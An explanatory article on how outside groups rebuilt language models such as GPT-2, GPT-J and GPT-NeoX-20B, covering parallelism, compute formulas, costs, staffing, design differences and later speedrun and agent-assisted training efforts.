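# Open replications of frontier language models as evidence on rebuilding AI systems

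## What counts as rebuilding a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the preceding ones. Today's chatbots run on such models. Since 2019, the companies that train the best-known models have often published a paper about a model but withheld its code, its training data or parts of the method. Outside groups have tried to build equivalents from whatever was public. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in 2020, and Meta rebuilt it at full size under the name OPT. BigScience, an international collaboration around the company Hugging Face, trained a multilingual counterpart called BLOOM. AI2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, has released entire training runs as OLMo, and in 2025 many teams tried to replicate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the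 Chinese company DeepSeek. These groups wrote down much of what they spent and what went wrong, which provides evidence on how much of an AI system a competent team can recreate from a partial description, and at what cost.

### How training works

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers the network multiplies its inputs by. A large model has billions of them. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, the long first phase of training, it predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the parameters slightly.

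The loss measures how bad the model's guesses are. The standard version, cross-entropy loss, is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that this loss falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and computation grow, and that the early part of a run roughly predicts the rest. A rebuilding team can therefore often tell from the loss whether a run is on course. In a divergence, the loss climbs and does not recover. The team then usually goes back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and changes something before trying again.

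Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports that a full BLOOM checkpoint takes up 2.3 terabytes, while the weights alone take up 329 gigabytes in 16-bit form. The rest is a higher-precision copy of the weights and the optimizer's records, which a team needs to resume training but not to run the finished model. A company can therefore publish usable weights and reveal little about how it made them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, whatever else its makers withhold. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints.

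After pretraining, most developers train a model further on chosen examples or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Another method is distillation, which trains a model on text that another model produced. Distillation lets a team copy some of the original model's behaviour without finding out how the original acquired it.

### The layers of a training stack

A model's training stack is everything needed to produce and run it. The lowest layer is the hardware. BLOOM was trained on 384 Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs), eight to a machine, with 32 more as spares. Fast links connected the GPUs inside each machine, a dedicated network connected the machines, and the machines shared a disk system. Cluster software runs on this hardware and starts jobs, carries data between GPUs and handles machine failures.

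Rebuilding a language model also requires training code, which is difficult to write mainly because a large model does not fit on one GPU. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimates that training GPT-3 on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip, would take about 288 years, even if the model could fit on it. Engineers divide the work among GPUs in three ways, which they usually combine.

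- In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different slice of the text, then pool their corrections so that all copies stay identical.
- Tensor parallelism splits the individual layers, so that each GPU holds a part of every large matrix. The GPUs must exchange results within every layer, which is practical only over very fast links, normally those inside one machine.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a consecutive block of layers. The batch passes through in small portions, like work along an assembly line, and GPUs stand idle while the line fills and empties. With p stages and m portions, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the useful time under the simplest schedules, so four stages and 32 portions lose about 9%.

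The degrees of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism multiply to give the total number of GPUs. For a model of 145.6 billion parameters on 1,536 GPUs, Narayanan and colleagues used 8-way tensor and 8-way pipeline parallelism, which leaves 24 copies of the model for data parallelism. They also found that a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed, even on a fast network. A description of the model's architecture includes none of this, and a team that has to work it out again uses machine time on the search.

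The data pipeline collects text, filters it, removes duplicates, combines the sources in set proportions and splits the result into tokens. The recipe is the set of choices about the model and its training: the number and width of the layers, the size of each batch, the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the number format.

Some training runs have failed because of their number format. GPUs calculate faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, and two 16-bit formats are common. FP16 uses five bits for the exponent, which sets the range, and ten for the fraction, which sets the precision. BF16 uses eight and seven. The largest number FP16 can hold is about 65,000, so 250 × 250 fits but 300 × 300 overflows. BF16 has the same range as the 32-bit format but is less precise than FP16. Hugging Face explains that training tolerates this loss of precision well because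 later steps correct small errors and the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights. BigScience switched to BF16 only after a large trial in FP16 had failed.

Evaluation covers the benchmarks, the wording of the prompts and the scoring code. Serving, the top layer, is the software that loads the finished weights and answers users' requests. Companies disclose these layers very unevenly. The GPT-3 paper described the architecture and learning rates in enough detail for outsiders to borrow them, but gave much less detail about the data. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), the paper on EleutherAI's largest model of that period, called the training data "almost certainly the biggest known unknown factor" in any comparison with GPT-3.

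### Reruns, replications and new models

People use "reproduce" to mean at least three different things. An exact rerun repeats a training run with the original code, data and settings, so outsiders can attempt one only if the makers have published all three. In a replication, an outside team tries to produce a model like a particular original from what is publicly known, filling the gaps by inference or experiment. A team that designs and trains its own model of similar size and purpose, without trying to match a particular original, has made a new model of the same class. This provides little evidence about whether the team could have recreated somebody else's system.

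The boundary between a replication and a new model is blurred in practice, and GPT-NeoX-20B has elements of both. Black and colleagues took most of its settings from the GPT-3 paper. They interpolated its learning rate from those of OpenAI's 13- and 175-billion-parameter models, because OpenAI had not trained one with 20 billion. They also used their own dataset and tokenizer and changed how the network encodes the position of a word.

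A replication's closeness to the original should be judged in two ways. Recipe match is how closely the architecture, data, settings and training length follow the original's. Score match is how close the benchmark results are under the same test procedure. Either can occur without the other. A distilled model may reach the original's scores by a quite different method, and a team may follow every published setting and still score lower because of an unpublished detail.

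It is also hard to establish that a rebuilt model matches the original's scores, because the original is often available only through a paid interface. Black and colleagues had to infer the sizes of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold, because the company had not officially confirmed them. They tested the open models both with and without worked examples in the prompt, but could afford to test the GPT-3 models only without them.

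### Withheld documentation as a natural experiment

The cleanest way to measure how much documentation matters would be a trial that gave dozens of equally good teams the same budget, gave each a random share of the original model's files, and compared how far they got. Nobody will pay for that. The available evidence is closer to a natural experiment, in which something outside the researchers' control exposes groups to different conditions and the researchers compare the outcomes. *Natural Experiments*, a review of the method in public health, traces it to John Snow's study of cholera in nineteenth-century London. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives a recent example. Scotland set a minimum price for alcohol in 2018 and England had no similar policy, so researchers could compare trends in alcohol-related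 deaths and hospital admissions in the two countries.

A company that publishes a model's results but not its code unintentionally creates a similar situation for other teams, who know that the system works but have only an incomplete account of how to build it. The amount missing varies, from a paper with neither code nor data to a complete release, and the definition that Craig and colleagues use allows for differing degrees of exposure. Such cases are still appearing. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote that DeepSeek was the only developer of the new reasoning models to have shared detailed information on its training methods.

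The replications fit only loosely, though. Craig and colleagues report that some methodologists accept only cases in which exposure was as good as random. The replications don't meet that standard, because companies chose what to withhold, teams chose what to rebuild, and failed attempts are less likely to produce a paper. They also lack a proper control group. They can show that a given team managed a given rebuild with given resources, which sets an upper limit on the resources needed, but they are much weaker evidence on how often such attempts succeed.

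### Five measures

Five measures make the cases comparable, and each has its own difficulties.

1. Calendar time runs from the start of the project to the release of the model.
2. Staff means the people who did the work and, where known, how much of their time it took. Author lists and volunteer counts are poor guides, and borrowed expertise is easy to miss. Hugging Face put more than half a dozen full-time employees on BLOOM, but it also credits engineers at Microsoft and Nvidia, who had written the software that BigScience adapted and who advised the team.
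3. Compute is the amount of calculation, in GPU-hours (one GPU used for one hour) or in arithmetic operations. Ideally it includes failed and exploratory runs. Many papers give only the final one.
4. Undisclosed details are the settings, data choices or engineering fixes that the original's makers did not publish and the rebuilding team had to find. A count of them is a minimum, since a team can list only the gaps that it noticed.
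5. Closeness to the original is recipe match and score match, kept apart.

Calendar time includes more than the final training run. Erben and colleagues put the training of a state-of-the-art model at two to four months, and BLOOM's final run took about three and a half. Yet Hugging Face thanks the project's outside engineers for 14 months of work. The rest of that time went on preparation and trials, including several months on the failed FP16 run. Hardware failures during the final run need not add much time. By one estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, GPU failures every three hours reduced Meta's efficiency in training Llama 3 by only about 1%. Training time depends mostly on how many GPUs a team has, while calendar time also includes working out what to run on them, which is the part that missing documentation lengthens.

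### Counting compute

For pretraining, the number of operations follows from two figures that developers often publish:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass, when the network computes its guess, takes two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about four because it needs gradients for both the weights and the intermediate results. Kaplan and colleagues derived the formula this way. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, used the same count for the company's own totals. It left out attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, because attention typically accounts for less than 10% of the computation.

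The approximation is still useful. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple formula's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N counts only the active parameters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extends the count to reinforcement learning. Generating an answer and checking it against a reference model each take one forward pass, or two operations per parameter for each generated token. Learning from the answer takes the usual six, for a total of ten.

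The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, which in large models don't fit in the GPUs' memory. A common remedy is to discard most of them and run the forward pass again when they are needed. This adds two operations per parameter and token, so the hardware performs about 8ND operations in total. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) found that full recomputation increased running time by 30–40%. They then showed how to avoid most of it, which made training a 530-billion-parameter model 29% faster. Training the same model on the same chips can therefore take noticeably fewer GPU-hours a year or two later.

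When a team reports machine time instead, the conversion is

operations = GPU-hours × 3,600 × sustained operations per second per GPU

Narayanan and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (N) and 300 billion tokens (D), would take 34 days on 1,024 A100s, each sustaining 140 trillion operations per second. That is roughly 830,000 GPU-hours. The hardware count is therefore 4.2 × 10²³ operations, or 8ND, while the 6ND count is 3.15 × 10²³. Both counts describe the same training, so comparing one project's hardware count with another's 6ND count introduces a spurious difference of a third.

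Sustained speed is the least certain part of the conversion. An A100 can in theory perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the GPT-3 example ran at 45% of the peak. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example in which 370,000 GPU-hours on the newer H100 chip come to 6.5 × 10²³ operations, which implies about half of that chip's peak. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models, so GPU-hours alone determine the amount of computation only to within a factor of three. They report that when there is enough information to estimate compute both ways, the two results typically agree and differ by at most a factor of two.

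## GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J: the first small rebuilds

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion, to mass-produce misleading text. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million one in August and the full model in November. Until then, anyone who wanted the largest model had to rebuild it from a paper, the code for running GPT-2 and the weights of the smaller versions. OpenAI did not release the training code or WebText, the roughly eight million web pages used to train the model.

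### Two copies of GPT-2

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter model in the spring of 2019. By his account in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he had taught himself machine learning and had never used a Transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, or a TPU, Google's own AI chip. Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud programme lent him hardware with few formalities and eventually gave him access to a pod of 512 TPU v3 cores, which he considered more powerful than OpenAI's machine. The training run took about a week, with interruptions. Leahy estimated that he worked around 200 hours on the project and spent €600–800 on preparing the data and testing.

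His model had the right size but scored far worse than the original. Researchers often report a language model's loss as perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss: a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely tokens. In an *Addendum* to his account, Leahy gave these figures:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
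| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

OpenAI's paper reported that even the smallest GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 35 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Leahy at first believed his model was much better than it was. He had let training and test data mix, used metrics whose mathematics he didn't understand, and published samples from a half-trained version. He credits OpenAI with helping him find out how well the model actually performed.

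He also listed the places where his method might differ from OpenAI's. He did not know how OpenAI had used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, or how it had varied the learning rate. He could not fit both the model and the records of Adam, the usual optimizer, into the TPU's memory, so he used Adafactor, which needs less memory. He scraped newer web links and guessed that OpenAI had joined its documents with an end-of-text marker. He also chose, on his own initiative, to make the input favour long texts. Leahy thought he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix, but he stopped there, so it is unclear which of these differences made the model worse. He at first decided against releasing the model, but a copy of his project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows that he later offered it for download.

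Two master's students at Brown University came much closer in August. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. The students had no experience in language modelling either, and the same Google programme supplied their TPUs. They valued the computing time for one training run at about $50,000.

The students' main advantage was a working codebase. They adapted the code of Grover, a text generator from the University of Washington and AI2 whose largest version was about the size of GPT-2, and kept its settings almost unchanged. That spared them most of the choices that Leahy had to make alone. They still had to guess how to prepare the data, because OpenAI had written that it collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes but had said little about how it cleaned them. The students removed Wikipedia, text in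 other languages and near-duplicates, and dropped any document shorter than 128 tokens. A sample of WebText that OpenAI released later contained documents as short as 40 tokens and none longer than 1,024, so the students had set their minimum too high and missed an upper limit. They tried several times to reach GPT-2's makers with questions, without success.

Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* reports that Gokaslan and Cohen wanted to show that such work did not require a rich, elite laboratory. They also argued that OpenAI's staged release made sense only if GPT-2 was hard to copy, which they said it was not. Their result supports the claim that copying it did not take unusual skill, at least for people with donated hardware and someone else's tested code. Leahy had the hardware and the paper but not the tested code, and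 his model fell far short of GPT-2. The lack of tested code is the most likely explanation, but this is uncertain because there were only two attempts and they differed in many other ways.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-3

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. It covered eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and listed the number of layers, layer width, batch size and learning rate for each. OpenAI also described how the learning rate rose and fell during training and stated that every model had trained on 300 billion tokens. Leahy had lacked this kind of information about GPT-2.

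The GPT-3 paper named five sources of training data and gave their shares of the mix. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60%, an enlarged WebText 22%, two book collections 8% each and Wikipedia 3%. An appendix outlined how the data was filtered and duplicates removed. But OpenAI did not release the dataset or say which books the two collections contained. It also withheld the training code and gave no detailed account of how it had divided the largest model among its GPUs. It released no weights at any size, and from June 2020 outsiders could use GPT-3 only through the paid interface, at first by invitation.

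### EleutherAI, the Pile and GPT-Neo

Leahy started EleutherAI in July 2020 with Leo Gao and Sid Black. It began as a Discord server where volunteers discussed building an open counterpart to GPT-3, and it relied on the same Google programme for TPUs.

The volunteers could not get GPT-3's training data, so they built their own dataset, the Pile, and released it at the end of December 2020. It contained 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 sources, including web pages, books, medical papers, preprints, court opinions and computer code. Common Crawl pages made up only about 18% of the Pile, compared with 60% of OpenAI's mix, because the group expected more varied and more technical text to produce a better model. As a result, EleutherAI's models from then on could match GPT-3's scores but could not replicate its training. The Pile was public, unlike GPT-3's data, but in 2023 the site that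 hosted its largest book collection took that collection down after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. An exact rerun of EleutherAI's own models is therefore harder now than it was in 2021.

In March 2021 the group released GPT-Neo in two sizes, 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Black and others had written the code with Mesh TensorFlow, a Google library for splitting a model across many TPUs. As in the GPT-3 paper, layers that attend to the whole text alternate with layers that attend only to nearby tokens. The larger model trained on 420 billion tokens, 40% more than GPT-3, but still performed worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

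### GPT-J and the new code

EleutherAI then gave up on the Mesh TensorFlow code. The group had too few TPUs on loan for a model of GPT-3's full size, and it turned to donated GPUs and new software for what became GPT-NeoX-20B. Ben Wang, a member who preferred to keep using TPUs, wrote a separate codebase with advice from Aran Komatsuzaki. He used JAX, another Google library, which let him write ordinary numerical code and specify how to divide it among the chips.

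A standard Transformer layer runs attention first, then a feed-forward step that processes each token separately. Wang also changed this design, running the two in parallel so that the chips had to exchange results less often. On the same pod of 256 TPU v3 cores, his 6-billion-parameter model processed about 151,000 tokens a second, compared with 148,000 for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, which made its training more than twice as fast for its size.

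Wang and Komatsuzaki released the result, GPT-J-6B, in June 2021. It had trained on the Pile for about five weeks and 402 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule that comes to 1.5 × 10²² operations, about a fifth more than OpenAI spent on the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. At Google's list price the TPUs would have cost roughly $215,000. EleutherAI published these scores with the model, in per cent correct and without worked examples in the prompt:

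| Model | LAMBADA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 51.2 | 59.4 | 50.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7B | 62.2 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 73.0 |
| GPT-3, 2.7B | 67.1 | 62.3 | 62.8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 69.7 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 76.5 |
| GPT-3, 6.7B | 70.3 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 78.0 |

GPT-Neo trails its GPT-3 counterpart by 2.6 to 7 points. GPT-J is within 1.5 points of a slightly larger GPT-3 model on all four tests and ahead on one. The GPT-3 figures come from OpenAI's paper and the others from EleutherAI's own test code, so a difference of a point may mean nothing. Both EleutherAI models trained on the Pile, so the dataset probably doesn't explain GPT-Neo's larger gap. The network design and the code are more likely explanations, but nobody ran an experiment to separate them. Thirteen months after the GPT-3 paper, a few volunteers with borrowed chips had roughly matched the scores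 of a GPT-3 model about 4% the size of the largest one.

### GPT-2 again, from 2024 to 2026

People kept rebuilding GPT-2 after the details OpenAI had withheld no longer mattered, and these later rebuilds show how fast the cost of reproducing a known result can fall. The best-documented series is by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla.

In May 2024 Karpathy trained the smallest GPT-2 with llm.c, a program of about 4,000 lines that doesn't use the usual machine-learning libraries. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported that the run took 90 minutes on eight A100s and cost $20. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* covers the full-sized model, which he trained later that year on a machine with eight H100s.

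Karpathy's next project, nanochat, covers every step from raw text to a working chatbot. When he published it in October 2025, it needed about 12 hours on eight H100s to slightly outperform GPT-2 (Willison, 2025). Karpathy then opened a public contest to reduce that time. A run counts if its model beats GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines the results of 22 tests. RepoPilot, a service that summarises code projects, lists the latest record as 1.65 hours, dated 14 March 2026.

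| Date | Run | Hardware | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 | $43,000 |
| 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100 | 24 | $672 |
| October 2025 | nanochat at launch | 8 H100 | 12 | $288 |
| January 2026 | nanochat, first record | 8 H100 | 3.04 | $73 |
| Early March 2026 | nanochat, new dataset | 8 H100 | 2.02 | $48 |
| 9 March 2026 | nanochat, agents' changes | 8 H100 | 1.80 | $43 |
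| 14 March 2026 | nanochat, latest record | 8 H100 | 1.65 | $40 |

The nanochat costs assume $24 an hour for the machine. The 2019 figure is less reliable than it looks, because Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) takes it from a Reddit thread and a model card rather than an OpenAI publication.

These runs also differ in what they rebuild. In llm.c, Karpathy kept GPT-2's design but replaced its training data with FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. In nanochat, he also changed the position encoding, activation function, attention pattern and optimizer, so it is a different model that reaches GPT-2's score. Whether a model matches GPT-2 also depends on the test. The blog post *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (suzyahyah, 2025) reports a model that matched the smallest GPT-2 on HellaSwag but not on LAMBADA or WikiText.

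### Where the savings came from

Karpathy credits the drop in cost from $43,000 to $73 to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Published prices and speeds allow a rough breakdown.

In 2019, Google charged $8 an hour for a TPU v3 board with an advertised peak of 420 trillion operations per second. An H100 at $3 an hour has a peak of about 990 trillion in BF16, so a dollar now buys a little over six times as much peak computation. The total saving is about 590-fold, with other factors accounting for a combined reduction of more than 90-fold.

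Most of that remainder comes from doing less computation. At peak speed, the 32 boards could have performed 8.1 × 10²¹ operations in 168 hours. If they sustained 20% to 60% of that, the usual range, GPT-2 took between 1.6 × 10²¹ and 4.9 × 10²¹ operations. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the January run took 4.3 × 10¹⁹, 40 to 110 times fewer. The H100s in that run averaged about half their peak speed, so better use of the chips can account for a factor of two or three at most.

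The NanoGPT speedrun, a separate contest, gives a cleaner measure of what better methods can do because it holds the hardware and training text constant. Entrants compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss in the least time. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. They reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain from code and algorithms alone. METR cautions that training at this scale probably differs greatly from training a model with more than 100 billion parameters.

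The speedrun's 45-minute starting point was llm.c running on eight H100s. The same job had taken 90 minutes on A100s, so the newer chips halved the time, but they did not lower the cost. At the $28 an hour that Tom's Hardware gives for an H100 machine in 2024, 45 minutes cost $21.

The effect of data is harder to isolate, because nobody has retrained nanochat on WebText. The one direct comparison is from March 2026, when Karpathy switched from FineWeb-EDU, a selection of educational web pages, to Nvidia's ClimbMix. That change, made along with a slightly smaller model, reduced training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. He had already tried three other datasets, each with worse results, before a contributor found ClimbMix. Earlier changes had saved less, about 4% from FP8, an 8-bit number format, and 5% from a larger batch.

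Small gains of this kind are close in size to the random variation between runs. Karpathy ran the ClimbMix version seven times with identical settings, and CORE ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Three of the seven runs scored below GPT-2, and the average was 0.0006 above GPT-2's score. He therefore also compares validation loss, which varies less between runs on the same data.

These prices leave out how much Karpathy saved by building on known results. OpenAI had to discover that a model of this design and size was worth training. Karpathy already knew this and had the original's weights to test against. He took most of his improvements from the speedrun, where other people had already paid for the failed experiments. The $73 covers one run of a finished recipe, not the search for it. Even good results from small trials could mislead him. The batch size he had tuned on a 12-layer model turned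 out to be too small at 26 layers, and he concluded that settings need checking at the target size.

### Agents take over part of the search

In March 2026 Karpathy handed some of this search to an AI coding agent, a language model that edits and runs programs by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up training, though The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that it worked for a single night. The agent experimented on a 12-layer model, and this time the changes also worked on a 24-layer model, cutting the record from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy then told the agent to look for ideas in the speedrun's code. Some of the design changes it borrowed helped, and the time fell to 1.65 hours.

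The first round of the search took two days on one eight-GPU machine, or about $1,150 at nanochat's prices. The resulting changes made each later run about $5 cheaper, and anyone who copies the published code gets them for free.

Researchers have since tested agents on the speedrun more systematically and compared them with the human records. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents the code for one record and asked them to reproduce the next, with hints ranging from pseudocode to a paper-style description. Agents at the time struggled even with detailed hints. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 newer models on a version of the contest focused on the optimizer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record in just under nine days.

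## GPT-NeoX-20B: a volunteer group aims at GPT-3

When EleutherAI released GPT-J in June 2021, its main project was GPT-NeoX, a new codebase for training on GPUs, which had already been waiting months for hardware. In the introduction to the code, *GPT-NeoX*, EleutherAI said it hoped to train and release a 175-billion-parameter replication of GPT-3, with smaller models along the way. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model that mostly scored between the 6.7- and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models. EleutherAI left the 175-billion-parameter goal in the introduction after that release but never trained a model of that size.

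### Thirteen months from offer to release

According to VentureBeat, the group had moved to GPUs because it had concluded that Google's donated TPUs would take more than two years to train a model like GPT-3. CoreWeave, a US cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power, then approached the group. According to EleutherAI (2021), Stella Biderman announced the deal in early January 2021. The deal involved no money. CoreWeave would provide the GPUs for a model on the scale of GPT-3, and EleutherAI would thank the company loudly, publish the weights and try to distil the model into something cheaper to run.

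In March Sid Black told members that the code was mostly stable and the project was mainly waiting for hardware. By July the group believed its code could handle 175 billion parameters, but it had no machine to prove this on because a global chip shortage had delayed the GPUs. When people asked about dates, Connor Leahy pointed to the shortage and reminded them that everyone on the project had a day job.

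The cluster arrived in the second half of 2021, with twelve servers of eight A100s each. According to EleutherAI's later account, its members had never worked with InfiniBand, the type of network that connected the servers, and needed two weeks of trial and error to get acceptable results from it. They started the run without planning where to store its checkpoints. Each checkpoint took up 268 gigabytes with the optimizer state included, so the 150 that the group wanted to keep came to about 40 terabytes, more than the disk could hold. The members decided to move files by hand during the run, but they forgot more than once, and the run crashed when the disk filled up.

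EleutherAI had planned to release the model at the end of 2021, but the loss was still falling after one full pass through the Pile, so the group began a second pass and stopped training in late January. On 2 February, EleutherAI (2022) announced the model as the result of a "year-long odyssey" of shipping delays, technical problems and "aggressively boring debugging". It released the weights a week later. It had delayed them as a favour to CoreWeave, which was already offering the model through a paid service, and used the week to write a first draft of the paper.

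The group released the weights about thirteen months after the deal was announced, and the final training run took only two and a half of those months.

### The compute, counted twice

Black and colleagues reported enough detail to calculate the model's training compute in two ways. The final run took 1,830 hours on 96 A100s, each sustaining 117 trillion operations per second:

96 × 1,830 × 3,600 × 1.17 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7.4 × 10²² operations

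The other method starts from the text. The model trained for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, which makes 472 billion tokens. The GPUs discarded their intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, so the appropriate formula is 8ND rather than 6ND:

8 × (2.0 × 10¹⁰) × (4.72 × 10¹¹) ≈ 7.6 × 10²² operations

The two results agree to within 3%. The machine time also fits the paper's figures for training length better than the 400 billion tokens given in EleutherAI's retrospective. Training on that many tokens would need only 6.4 × 10²² operations, about 14% less than the machine time implies.

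Each GPU performed 117 trillion operations per second, or 37.5% of its theoretical peak, compared with 45% in Nvidia's estimate for GPT-3. Black and colleagues split each copy of the model over the eight GPUs of one server, which kept the heaviest traffic inside the servers. They used two-way tensor and four-way pipeline parallelism and ran twelve copies side by side. With four pipeline stages and 32 portions per batch, the GPUs spent about 9% of their time waiting.

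Trials of the parallel setup, testing and evaluation took the equivalent of another 920 hours on the same cluster. The final run therefore used about 176,000 GPU-hours and the rest of the work about 88,000. Many teams report only the final run, but Black and colleagues also reported the other work, which made up a third of the project's GPU time. Their total still excludes the TPU time for GPT-Neo and GPT-J, although the group had learned much of what it knew from those projects.

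The same figures explain most of the gap between 20 and 175 billion parameters. Training GPT-3 takes about 4.2 × 10²³ operations when the GPUs recalculate their intermediate results. At the speed EleutherAI achieved, its 96 GPUs would have needed 433 days of uninterrupted training. Nvidia's estimate of 34 days assumed 1,024 GPUs, more than ten times as many. Better documentation from OpenAI might have saved EleutherAI some preparation, but the group would still have needed several times more hardware. It is unknown whether the volunteers could have kept a 175-billion-parameter run going, because they never had the chance to try.

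### Seventeen authors, five builders

An appendix lists what each of the paper's seventeen authors did. Black was the lead developer, and Biderman was the lead scientist and project manager. They built the training infrastructure with Eric Hallahan, Quentin Anthony and Samuel Weinbach. Black, Biderman, Anthony and Weinbach also worked on scaling and optimization. Michael Pieler helped with the position encoding, and USVSN Sai Prashanth and Ben Wang did other engineering work.

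Leo Gao, Laurence Golding, Horace He, Jason Phang, Shivanshu Purohit and Jonathan Tow worked on experiments and evaluation. Gao also worked on the model's implications for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Leahy, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds are credited only for that alignment work.

By this list, eight people did engineering and five of them built the training system, so the paper has more than three times as many authors as the core team had members. The list has gaps, though, because EleutherAI's citation for the codebase names sixteen people, seven of whom are not authors of the paper. Nobody published the hours they worked, so the project's effort can't be converted into staff-years.

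The volunteers had varied backgrounds. In EleutherAI's 2021 account, Hallahan was an undergraduate, Phang a doctoral student and Golding a web developer. Purohit, a machine-learning engineer, had found his first stable job partly through friends he made at EleutherAI. They built their code on Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, two libraries for training large models on many GPUs, and CoreWeave's staff provided the infrastructure. GPT-NeoX-20B is therefore evidence of what a small part-time team can do with professional software and a donated cluster.

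Relying on unpaid work also caused problems that became clear after the release. Wang and Gao joined OpenAI, Leahy founded a company called Conjecture, and activity at EleutherAI fell so far that members wondered whether the group was finished. Leahy had found that he couldn't get people to do boring work without paying them. Biderman similarly concluded that EleutherAI was teaching its members skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. She reorganised it as a non-profit institute. By the end of 2022 other groups had released open models as large as GPT-3, so EleutherAI no longer saw a need to train one itself and turned to studying how models work.

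### Where the design departs from GPT-3

EleutherAI meant GPT-NeoX-20B to resemble GPT-3 but changed parts of the design. Some changes were meant to improve the model, and others saved computing time or programming work.

One change concerns how the model keeps track of word order. GPT-3 learns a separate vector for each position in the text and adds it to the vector of the token there. GPT-NeoX-20B uses rotary embeddings, which work inside the attention step. Attention compares two tokens by multiplying a "query" vector q from one with a "key" vector k from the other. Rotary embeddings treat pairs of numbers in these vectors as points on a plane and turn each point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If Rₘ is the rotation for position m, then for tokens at positions m and n

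(Rₘq) · (Rₙk) = q · (Rₙ₋ₘk)

Position therefore affects the comparison only through the distance between the tokens. The pairs turn at different speeds, so some are sensitive to small distances and others to large ones. Black and colleagues had used the method before with good results. Like GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B applies it to only a quarter of each vector's dimensions, which gave the best balance between performance and speed in early experiments.

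The model also runs attention and the feed-forward step in parallel, as GPT-J does. This had made training 15% faster in Wang's earlier code, with a similar loss early in training. Unlike GPT-3, the model attends to the whole text in every layer, which kept the code simpler.

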